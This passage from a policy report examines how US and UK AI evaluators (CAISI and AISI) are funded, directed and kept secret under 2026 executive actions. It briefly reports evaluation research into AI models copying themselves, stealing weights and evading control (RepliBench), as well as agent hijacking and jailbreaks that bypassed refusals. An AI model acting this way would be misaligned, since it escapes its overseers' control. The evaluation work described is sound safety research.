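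### The June order and memorandum

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May 2026. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had already invited the heads of AI companies. Trump called off the signing that day because he disliked parts of the order and feared it might weaken the United States in its competition with China, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026).

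He signed a revised version on 2 June. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, and some industry officials wanted 14 days. The signed order allows up to 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the change as a compromise between officials worried about security and officials opposed to regulation.

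Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to design a voluntary testing program. The NSA's director decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then give the government early access to those models and work with it to choose the outside partners who get access next. The order prohibits using these provisions to create a mandatory licensing system.

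Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the AI that military and intelligence agencies use themselves. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), the memorandum marks a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. The table compares the roles in the two documents.

| Body | Executive order, 2 June | Memorandum, 5 June |
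|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Helps lead the testing program; sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Helps coordinate a strategy for securing critical AI systems |
| NSA | Helps lead the testing program; its director designates covered models | Drafts testing methods for national security AI |
| Homeland Security and CISA | Help lead the testing program; direct cyber defense of civilian agencies | The department helps with the security strategy and a reserve of outside experts |
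| Director of National Intelligence | No named role | Drafts testing methods with the NSA; collects intelligence on foreign AI |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted on the program and on designations | Reviews testing methods before publication |
| Commerce, through NIST | Consulted on the program | No named role |
| CAISI | Not named | Not named |

The memorandum understandably leaves out CAISI, since the Commerce Department does not run weapons or spy agencies. CAISI's absence from the executive order matters more, because that order deals with commercial models before release, which OpenAI and Anthropic had been submitting to CAISI since the Biden administration. NIST's director can advise on how the program works, but the order does not list anyone from Commerce among the officials the NSA must consult about which models to designate. BGR notes another small change, which is that the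 signed order goes through the secretary of commerce, whereas the May draft went directly to NIST's director.

The memorandum also canceled President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, which had made CAISI, under its old name, the government's main contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing. The Commerce Department gave the center the same role when renaming it in 2025, but that was only a decision by the department.

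Some officials complained that the order told a new group to do work CAISI was already doing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. The report calls the order a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who advises the president on cybersecurity. Cairncross and other officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. White House officials had earlier told the center to take down an announcement of new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that the whole administration was working closely together.

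Ted Budd, a Republican senator, defended CAISI's research in a letter that month (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He sent copies to the secretaries of the Treasury, commerce and homeland security, the White House chief of staff and the director of the NSA. Of the five, only the commerce secretary has formal authority over CAISI.

### Export controls and a sidelined evaluator

Within about two weeks of the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used his department's own powers to impose export controls on Anthropic, which led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the controls as effectively a licensing regime, although the order had ruled out creating one under its testing program.

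CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its capabilities. But Transformer reports that these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI also played only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

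CAISI lost influence to people who had the president's attention, and not all of them came from security agencies. They included Bessent, who runs the US Treasury, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who had warned that excessive testing could slow innovation. They disagreed about how much testing the government should do.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the government to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. CAISI presumably took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because of that order. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

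On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department.

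The White House has not released the group's charter, but UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* summarizes press reports of a leaked copy. The group is to study threats to water, energy, finance and other essential services and consider whether AI companies should have to report security breaches. It has 120 days to write a report on the risks of AI, including standards for advanced models. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

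Clayton's position does not make CAISI part of the intelligence community. Under its reported charter, the group coordinates agencies and makes recommendations but does not command their staff. Its recommendations could still decide who tests frontier models, and intelligence and defense officials hold two of its four leading posts. Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue and has cited risk management at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who worked with Obernolte on AI legislation, criticized the group for lacking a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

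A month later, on 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story, published by ABC News, relies on two anonymous former officials who knew about continuing conversations. Critics quoted in the story worry that officials could change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, so the extent of the arrangement is not publicly known.

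An informal reporting line may leave no written order for Congress to examine, and it makes responsibility harder to trace. If a test result changes after a conversation with a White House aide, CAISI's formal superiors at NIST and Commerce may not know why. In November the center still had no permanent director who could have objected. In early December the Associated Press story was still the main public evidence for the arrangement. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to call witnesses and demand documents about it.

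### Money and presidential authority

None of these changes required national security funding. CAISI's regular appropriation came through the Commerce Department, and its technology loan came from another civilian agency. The president and his staff used their general powers over executive agencies, such as replacing officials, assigning work and coordinating policy.

Cairncross does not command NIST's staff, but his request to stop publishing carried weight, presumably because people at CAISI and Commerce believed the president would support him. If they had refused, the White House could have replaced them or asked Lutnick to give the same instruction.

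If the Pentagon paid CAISI $20 million a year to test models, it could, without involving the White House, choose which models and risks the money covered, limit who saw the results and decline to renew the agreement. Its leverage would grow as more of the center's staff depended on the money. If Congress put the $20 million in the defense bill instead, the center would also answer to the committees that oversee the military, which do some of their work in closed sessions.

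Funding CAISI through the Commerce Department avoids those pressures but does not protect it from the president. Security funding would expose it to the Pentagon's influence as well as the president's. The events of 2026 don't show how strong the Pentagon's influence would be, because CAISI never had security funding.

What an evaluator tests also affects who directs it. Once Mythos proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws, cybersecurity officials had a good reason to want a say in evaluating it, and they would have had that reason even if CAISI had kept the word "safety" in its name. Security officials will probably take an interest in any evaluator that studies dangerous capabilities when those capabilities become real, whoever pays for the work.

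Even H.R. 9363, the bill to put CAISI into law, would not necessarily have protected Burns from dismissal. Presidents can generally remove executive officials unless a law limits the grounds for removal, and the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to set such limits.

### When the tester is also a customer or an opponent

A department has one conflict of interest when it tests a model it wants to buy and a different one when it tests a model from a company it is in a dispute with. The Pentagon's cuts to its own test office suggest that a buyer in a hurry may not welcome testing. A department in a dispute with the developer has a reason to emphasize problems that strengthen its side. Even if the testers are honest, outsiders can't rule out pressure on them when they report to officials with a stake in the outcome and the results are secret.

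The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 involved both interests. In July 2025 the Pentagon had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Anthropic's Claude was already in use on classified networks. The Pentagon later demanded permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

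In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI could assemble scattered and individually harmless data into a detailed picture of a person's life, and that the law had not caught up. He also said current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic said its two restrictions had not, to its knowledge, stopped any government mission, and that it supported most other military uses.

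The Pentagon said it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. It objected to letting a private company decide. It argued that military officials answer to elected leaders and have to follow the law. In its view, a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation or leave commanders wondering whether a tool will work in a crisis. Emil Michael, now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, led the talks for the Pentagon.

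On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Anthropic sued in March, calling the measures unlawful retaliation. The government defended them as a decision about which suppliers it could trust. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that they probably violated the company's right to free speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

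The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed mainly about who should set the limits, but part of the disagreement was technical. Tests can help answer whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets without a person. Both sides had taken public positions before any independent body had published an answer, so neither could easily persuade the other with its own results.

The June memorandum supports the Pentagon's side without naming Anthropic. It requires security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military relies on or change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) lists this among the main points for government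 contractors. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year, and the memorandum lists testing as a possible reason. The Pentagon could therefore stop buying a company's models but continue to test them.

The executive order sharpens the conflict because the NSA, whose director designates covered models, belongs to the Pentagon. The director therefore decides whether the early-access program applies to a model even when the company that made it is in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. According to Mondaq, the order gives no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who may receive a covered model early, so officials also have some discretion over which organizations benefit.

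There is no public evidence that the NSA has changed a result to hurt Anthropic or help a preferred supplier. The program is also voluntary, although staying out may be hard for a developer that wants government business. The Commerce Department has a conflict as well as the Pentagon. It houses CAISI, promotes American technology exports and imposed the controls on Anthropic, so an evaluator there could face pressure to support a decision its own department has already made.

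### AISI's ministers and intelligence ties

Britain's AISI is also part of a civilian department and works closely with intelligence agencies. Those ties predate its change of name. In September 2023 the advisory board of its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, which intercepts communications and protects government networks. AISI now works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. According to Transformer, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became AISI's interim director in September 2025. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

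These ties let intelligence officials influence AISI but not direct it. GCHQ answers to the foreign secretary, while AISI is part of the science department. If GCHQ wanted AISI to drop a test, it would have to persuade AISI or ministers. GCHQ has more control over its own secrets, because it can share classified information on condition that AISI does not publish it.

Ministers can overrule AISI. The institute has no separate legal status, and its staff are civil servants who carry out the policy of the government of the day. The responsible secretary of state can change its priorities or decide against publishing a report. The prime minister can replace that minister or move the institute elsewhere, as Burnham's reorganization of the science department shows. Parliament can question ministers about these decisions, but it can't order AISI to run a test or release a result.

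British civil servants have more protection from sudden removal than CAISI's leaders had. A 2010 law requires most appointments to be made on merit through fair and open competition, and by convention officials keep their jobs when governments change. Even so, Liz Truss's government removed Tom Scholar, the Treasury's most senior official, within days of taking office in September 2022.

The department also has conflicts of interest. It wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and it signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services in February 2025, when it renamed AISI. It signed a similar one with OpenAI in July 2025. A critical evaluation of either company's models could embarrass ministers who had just praised the partnership.

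AISI nevertheless seems to have more influence with developers than CAISI. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI's much larger size may explain the difference, and companies may not list every contribution. But AISI's record shows that an evaluator can have intelligence contacts and report to a civilian minister while finding problems that developers acknowledge publicly.

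### The case for security direction

Security officials have information that a civilian evaluator lacks. The NSA can see some of the methods foreign hackers use and which American networks they are trying to enter. It can use this to design a test around a real attack, whereas a civilian team might have to work from public reports. It may also know that a foreign government has already found a flaw, which would make a model's ability to exploit that flaw a much more urgent concern.

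Agencies that already have classified computers, staff with security clearances and contacts at critical companies can also start work on a dangerous model sooner, because they don't have to negotiate access first. The June order gave departments 30 days to set up the clearinghouse for software flaws and 60 days to design the testing program. An evaluator with CAISI's staff would struggle to protect banks, hospitals and utilities on that schedule, even if it found the flaws first.

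The best argument for having senior officials direct the evaluator may be their access to the president. CAISI tested a model before the administration acted against Anthropic, and the result apparently made little difference. Officials such as Cairncross and Bessent could take their concerns directly to the people making the decision. They also persuaded an administration that had favored a hands-off approach to set up pre-release testing of models. Without their pressure, CAISI might have kept more control over the testing process, but the White House might have ignored it.

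These advantages are a stronger argument for close cooperation than for putting security officials in charge. CAISI already chaired a task force with the Pentagon, the NSA and the national laboratories, so it could get classified help without becoming part of any of them. AISI has hired from GCHQ and has an officer who advises the prime minister. Rapid action also depends on agreement among senior leaders. The White House canceled the May signing at the last minute, and in June its officials disagreed over Anthropic's models even though security officials were closely involved.

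Access to the president is harder to provide through cooperation alone. A civilian evaluator could have the right to brief the president's advisers, and a law could require the government to consider its findings before restricting or approving a model. Officials would then hear the findings but could still reject them. Putting a security official in charge of the evaluator might give its findings more weight, but that official would also have more power over what it tests and reports.

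## What security funding changes in the testing itself

CAISI and AISI both took on security missions while keeping their civilian budgets, so their records show how the mission alone affects testing. In the United States, security funding would add a legal limit, because agencies may spend an appropriation only on the purposes for which Congress provided it. If the Pentagon paid CAISI to test models, the tests would have to serve a defense need. Officials could easily justify testing whether a model helps hackers enter a military network, but they would struggle to justify studying whether chatbots give bad financial advice or which jobs AI is replacing.

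### From safety to security in the stated aims

Britain's institute began with a broad list of harms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas for the institute's first tests: misuse, such as help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons; effects on society, including bias, discrimination, privacy and psychological harm; how well a model's safeguards work; and loss of control, which covers models that deceive their operators or copy themselves without permission.

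When Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, the UK government announced that the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office and study, among other things, how to stop people using AI to make child sexual abuse images.

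The word "security" also changed meaning. In the 2023 paper, AI security meant protecting AI systems from attack or theft. In the new name, it means protecting the country from what people can do with AI. The 2023 paper had called much of that work "safety".

The American center's first tasks in November 2023 included setting standards for safety and testing, developing ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and providing test environments where researchers could study new risks and known harms. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists different tasks. CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons," and look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. It would also oppose foreign regulation that burdens American companies, which is closer to trade policy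 than to testing.

| Subject | AISI, November 2023 | AISI, since February 2025 | CAISI, since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, chemical and biological misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Outside its focus | Not listed |
| Privacy and psychological harm | Yes | Partly, as influence on people's views | Not listed |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Adversaries' AI systems | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
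| Effects on jobs | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Neither body had listed tests of AI's effects on jobs, so the security mission did not displace them. Britain's new AI Economics Institute is better suited to that subject.

AISI dropped bias from its testing, perhaps partly because a bias test needs someone to decide what a fair answer would be, and ministers may then have to defend that decision in public. A hacking test doesn't need that judgement, because the model either gets into a simulated network or it doesn't.

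In the United States, political preference probably mattered at least as much as security. MPost's *NIST's Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) describes a two-day exercise at a computer security conference in October 2024, where researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, for example by producing false information or exposing sensitive data. NIST finished a report on the exercise near the end of the Biden administration but did not publish it after Trump took office, because it might have conflicted with the new policies. That decision had little to do with national security, and neither did the call in the administration's AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation and diversity from NIST's general guidance on AI risk.

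Bias testing later returned as a test for political bias in a foreign competitor's models. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

Intelligence agencies can also have their own reasons to study bias. A NIST consortium of companies, universities and other organizations, renamed in May 2026, has a working group on bias and other limitations of generative AI. Executive Gov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that the group will work with IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning. Analysts who use language models need accurate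 summaries, so a security agency is helping research on bias continue. But the research is for intelligence analysis and may never cover bias in lending or hiring.

### Loss of control after the new names

The AI Security Institute still studies loss of control, which it could easily have dropped because the risk need not involve an enemy or a criminal. It lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas. Its autonomy research examines whether models can do their own AI research, copy themselves or evade attempts to control them.

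In April 2025, two months after its change of name, AISI also released RepliBench, a set of tests that breaks self-replication into steps such as renting computers, stealing a model's weights and keeping a copy running. The models tested could do several of the steps but struggled to pass identity checks or to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

The AI Security Institute also published a study of nearly 77,000 participants in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people. The 2023 list included persuasion as a possible harm to society. Persuasion also interests security officials, because a foreign government could use it.

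CAISI's work on loss of control is harder to judge. Its 2025 aims don't mention the subject. The DeepSeek evaluation came closest by measuring agent hijacking, in which an attacker's instructions divert an agent from its task. That test shows whether an outsider can take over a model, but not whether the model would evade control by itself. CAISI has alignment specialists such as Paul Christiano and may study the question internally, but it has published no results showing this since June 2026.

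### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI published a modest amount before the halt. In late 2024, under its old name, it published joint reports with AISI on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

The DeepSeek evaluation covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In software engineering and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow an attacker's instructions. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique to get around the models' refusals, that model responded to 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

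Readers could check some of this. Lutnick claimed that the report showed American AI dominating, but MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes CAISI's warning that its measurements had "methodological limitations." MeriTalk reports that DeepSeek's models cost 35 percent more than a comparable American one. But according to NIST's release, one American model costs 35 percent less than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance, which makes the DeepSeek model about 54 percent more expensive than that one model (1 ÷ 0.65 = 1.54). DeepSeek's weights are free to download, so a university could repeat the tests that used public benchmarks, but not those that used CAISI's private ones.

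The government began to withdraw information about CAISI's work in May 2026. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the announcement page was gone by the following Monday. The link later led to CAISI's general website. The department gave no reason at the time, but anonymous sources later attributed the removal to White House officials.

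Edwards (2026) explains in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release, including in classified environments. Experts from other agencies can take part through a task force that CAISI chairs. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to Edwards, but had published only a few.

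Officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing while they carried out Trump's executive order, but it kept testing models and working with other agencies, according to Hindustan Times. In early August the White House announced that it had finished the testing framework the order required, but CAISI's reports did not resume. That month, members of Congress began asking why. ABC News reported on 8 November that the center had stopped publishing its research. Other parts of the order may be unfinished, so officials could still give the original reason for the halt.

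The halt conflicts with the administration's plans for CAISI. The AI Action Plan directs the center to publish evaluations of frontier models from China, and NIST's FY2027 budget request sets yearly targets for published reports. If the halt continues, CAISI will miss those targets and have little to show the committees that decide its funding.

### The secret testing framework

The framework sets the terms on which developers give the government early access to their models, but the government has not published it. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, an Italian news report, describes the framework itself as unclassified but says part of the process is classified, including the benchmarks that determine whether a model is advanced enough to count.

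Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over the use of presidential power, requested the framework in August 2026 under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued four agencies on 1 September. The group also wants to know which companies take part in the program and what legal authority it has (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a spokesperson defended the White House's secrecy by arguing that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

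By mid-September, the White House science office had released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus (2026) found little in them except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions.

The two sides reached an agreement that month, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of records. The government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director listed 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the listed records.

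| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, privileged advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

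In the messages, officials told AI companies which outside organizations could use a model before its release. The earliest message is dated five weeks before the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the rules.

The government's evidence of its legal authority is also weak. It pointed to the draft executive order, which dates from three days after Trump canceled the first signing and includes discussion of legal authority between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The group had also asked for the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, the new clearinghouse for software flaws, but no record on the list fits that description.

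Some of the grounds for withholding are open to challenge. The national security exemption covers only classified information. If the framework was unclassified in September, the exemption can apply only if officials classified it later or if it includes classified passages that earlier reports missed. Courts don't normally let an agency withhold a policy it has adopted by calling it internal deliberation, although the White House has a separate privilege for presidential communications. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on these claims by 6 November.

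### When nobody outside can check a result

Outsiders need to know what tools the model had, how many attempts it got and how the testers graded it to judge whether a low score reflects the model or the testers' methods. Another evaluator can then repeat the test, and a much higher score would reveal a problem with the first test. If the result is secret, only a second team with security clearances can make this check.

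Secrecy also makes it hard to connect a test to a decision. For example, the public can't compare CAISI's findings about Anthropic's model with the export controls that followed. After an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face, outsiders can't tell whether officials had skipped a test, used an outdated one or never finished their review.

Allen worries that the administration could favor some companies over others, given its past retaliation against AI developers. None of the released records shows that the testing program has favored any company. But if the government published its criteria, a company could check whether officials had applied the same ones to its competitor.

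A hospital deciding whether to let an AI agent into its computer systems could use a government report on how easily attackers can hijack that agent. Without one, the hospital has to rely mainly on the developer's own tests. Those tests may be good, but the developer wants to sell the product.

### Clearances and partners

Classifying tests limits who can work on them. A presidential order from 1995 restricts security clearances in the United States to citizens, apart from limited access for a few foreigners with rare skills. Most permanent NIST employees already have to be citizens, so the rule matters more for contractors, university partners and visiting researchers. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens and could not take part in classified tests.

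Getting a Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average in 2024 and 2025, longer than the gap between many important model releases. A researcher who came to CAISI for two years would spend a third of that time waiting for clearance, but could do unclassified work in the meantime.

British rules put more weight on residence. Clearance for secret material normally requires five years in the country, and the highest level requires ten. Neither government publishes figures on how much vetting has slowed hiring at its AI evaluator.

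Secrecy can also stop a finding from reaching the people who need it. The nuclear weapons agency NNSA had to work around this problem when it helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, and the May 2026 agreements could create it again. If evaluators found a flaw in a model during a classified test, the company's engineers might not be allowed to read the details they needed to fix it.

The testing framework also restricts partners by having officials approve which organizations get early access to a model. A university laboratory that isn't approved can't find out which organizations are, or how the government chose them.

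AISI works more openly with outsiders under its security name. One of its research directors, Chris Summerfield, leads a laboratory at Oxford, and the institute gives grants to outside researchers. In May 2026 it signed an agreement with Australia's AI Safety Institute to share research findings and information on what frontier models can do. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* also mentions staff exchanges.

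Cooperating with Australia is easy because it already shares intelligence with Britain and the United States. But AISI also belongs to an international network of evaluators that has included Kenya and Singapore. CAISI and AISI have their own agreement to share research and model testing, according to Transformer. If CAISI moved most of its work onto classified systems, Britain could probably still see much of it through intelligence channels, but Kenya and Singapore probably could not.

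### Reasons for keeping results secret

Publishing some findings would help attackers. If a model discovers a flaw in widely used software, a transcript of the test may include working instructions for exploiting it. If test questions are published, developers might train their next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and its score would then mean little. These are good reasons to withhold transcripts and questions, but they rarely justify withholding the overall score or a general description of the method.

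Developers may also share more if they trust the evaluator to keep secrets. AI companies already give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports. A company would be reluctant to do this if its competitors could read about every weakness. Classified computers also protect better against theft, which matters most if a company hands over a model's weights.

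Technical methods may provide some of these benefits with less secrecy. In March 2026, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If these work, a company and an evaluator could each protect sensitive material without classifying the whole test.

The AI Security Institute shows that an evaluator can study serious security risks and still publish. For example, it compared the hacking abilities of models that anyone can download with those of closed models. It found that two recent downloadable Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. These results give companies a rough idea of how long they have to strengthen their defenses before attackers can download a model with similar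 abilities, but they don't include instructions for carrying out an attack.

AISI has also continued to speak publicly since moving closer to the prime minister. In July 2026 Burnham's government transferred it from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. On 30 November the prime minister's office published a letter to Burnham from the AI Security Institute (2026), a day after it was written. Ministers could still stop AISI from publishing, but so far neither its security mission nor its move to the Cabinet Office seems to have led them to do so.

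### Legal limits and habits

Some of these conditions come from law, while others depend on the preferences of whoever runs the evaluator.

| Condition | Basis | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of nuclear weapon designs | Atomic Energy Act | Congress |
| Use of defense money for defense purposes | Federal spending law | Congress |
| Protection of companies' trade secrets | Federal law | Congress, or the company by giving consent |
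| Clearances for classified tests | Presidential order | The president |
| CAISI's list of risks | Commerce Department statement | The secretary of commerce |
| AISI's decision not to focus on bias | Ministers' announcement | Ministers |
| Halt to CAISI's reports | Instruction from White House officials | The White House |

If CAISI does classified work, the rules on clearances and nuclear secrets apply whichever department houses it. But no known law requires the halt to its reports. The Commerce Department's 2025 statement put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations, so it could probably publish many of its findings without breaking any secrecy rule.

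Congress also influences what CAISI studies through instructions attached to its civilian funding, such as the FY2026 instruction on Chinese AI and the House committee's proposed instruction on chip security. Keeping CAISI out of the defense budget would therefore not be enough to bring back research on bias or consumer harm.

Civilian agencies can be secretive without a security reason. NIST's AI consortium grew to about 280 members under its original name, the AI Safety Institute Consortium. NIST did not publish records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

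Congress could pass a law requiring CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation by a deadline, with exceptions for classified details and trade secrets, and to show the full results to committee staff with security clearances. That would make an informal halt like the one in June 2026 much harder. But the law would cover only CAISI's own tests, so the White House could avoid it by giving the work to the NSA.

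## Other ways to pay for and house an evaluator

AI developers or security agencies could pay for some of the government's testing, and private auditors could do some of it instead. Congress could give CAISI a legal basis or move it to another department. The table shows who would pay under each arrangement, who could cut the funding and what the payer would gain.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can cut the money | What the payer gains |
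|---|---|---|---|
| Industry fees | AI developers | Congress, or officials who decline to collect or spend the fees | Faster, more predictable tests |
| A founding law | Taxpayers | Congress, every year | An evaluator with fixed duties |
| Orders from security agencies | Other federal agencies | The agency that places the order | Tests of its own choosing |
| Licensed auditors | AI developers | A developer that changes auditors | Evidence that it follows the rules |
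| A new host department | Taxpayers | Congress and the new department | More control over the evaluator |

### Drug review fees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it in the United States. Drug companies have paid part of the cost of these reviews since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. In FY2026 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. Industry fees fund about half of the FDA's total budget and roughly two-thirds of its spending on human drugs.

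Companies owe the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. In return they get faster decisions. The FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry every five years, and the current goals include acting on 90 percent of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them. Reviews took about two years in the early 1990s.

The deadlines may have made some decisions worse. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain. For the first ten years, the law also stopped the FDA from spending the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale. An AI evaluator with the same restriction could test a model before release but could not use its fees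 to retest it after the developer gave it new tools.

The FDA's fees partly protect its staff when appropriations lapse. For the shutdown that began in October 2025, the health department planned to furlough about 14 percent of FDA employees, compared with about three-quarters at the National Institutes of Health, which depends almost entirely on appropriations. Some FDA employees, such as food inspectors, would have kept working even without the fees, to protect public safety. The agency continued to review drugs with fees it had already collected, but it couldn't accept new applications that required a fee, because it needs an appropriations act to collect new fees.

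Fees did not prevent layoffs at the FDA, where the health department cut about 3,500 jobs in spring 2025. The department said it had spared drug reviewers, but the cuts included people who supported their work.

Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and the next renewal is due by the end of September 2027. The FDA can collect them only if its regular appropriation stays above a minimum. CAISI would need a similar rule. Without one, Congress could use a fee on AI companies to replace the center's $10 million instead of adding to it.

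### Cost recovery at the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, depends on industry even more. A 2019 law requires it to recover almost all of its budget, apart from certain excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. In recent years fees have covered about 85 percent of a budget of more than $900 million. A company pays by the hour for work on its own applications and inspections, and each operating reactor pays about $5 million a year toward shared costs.

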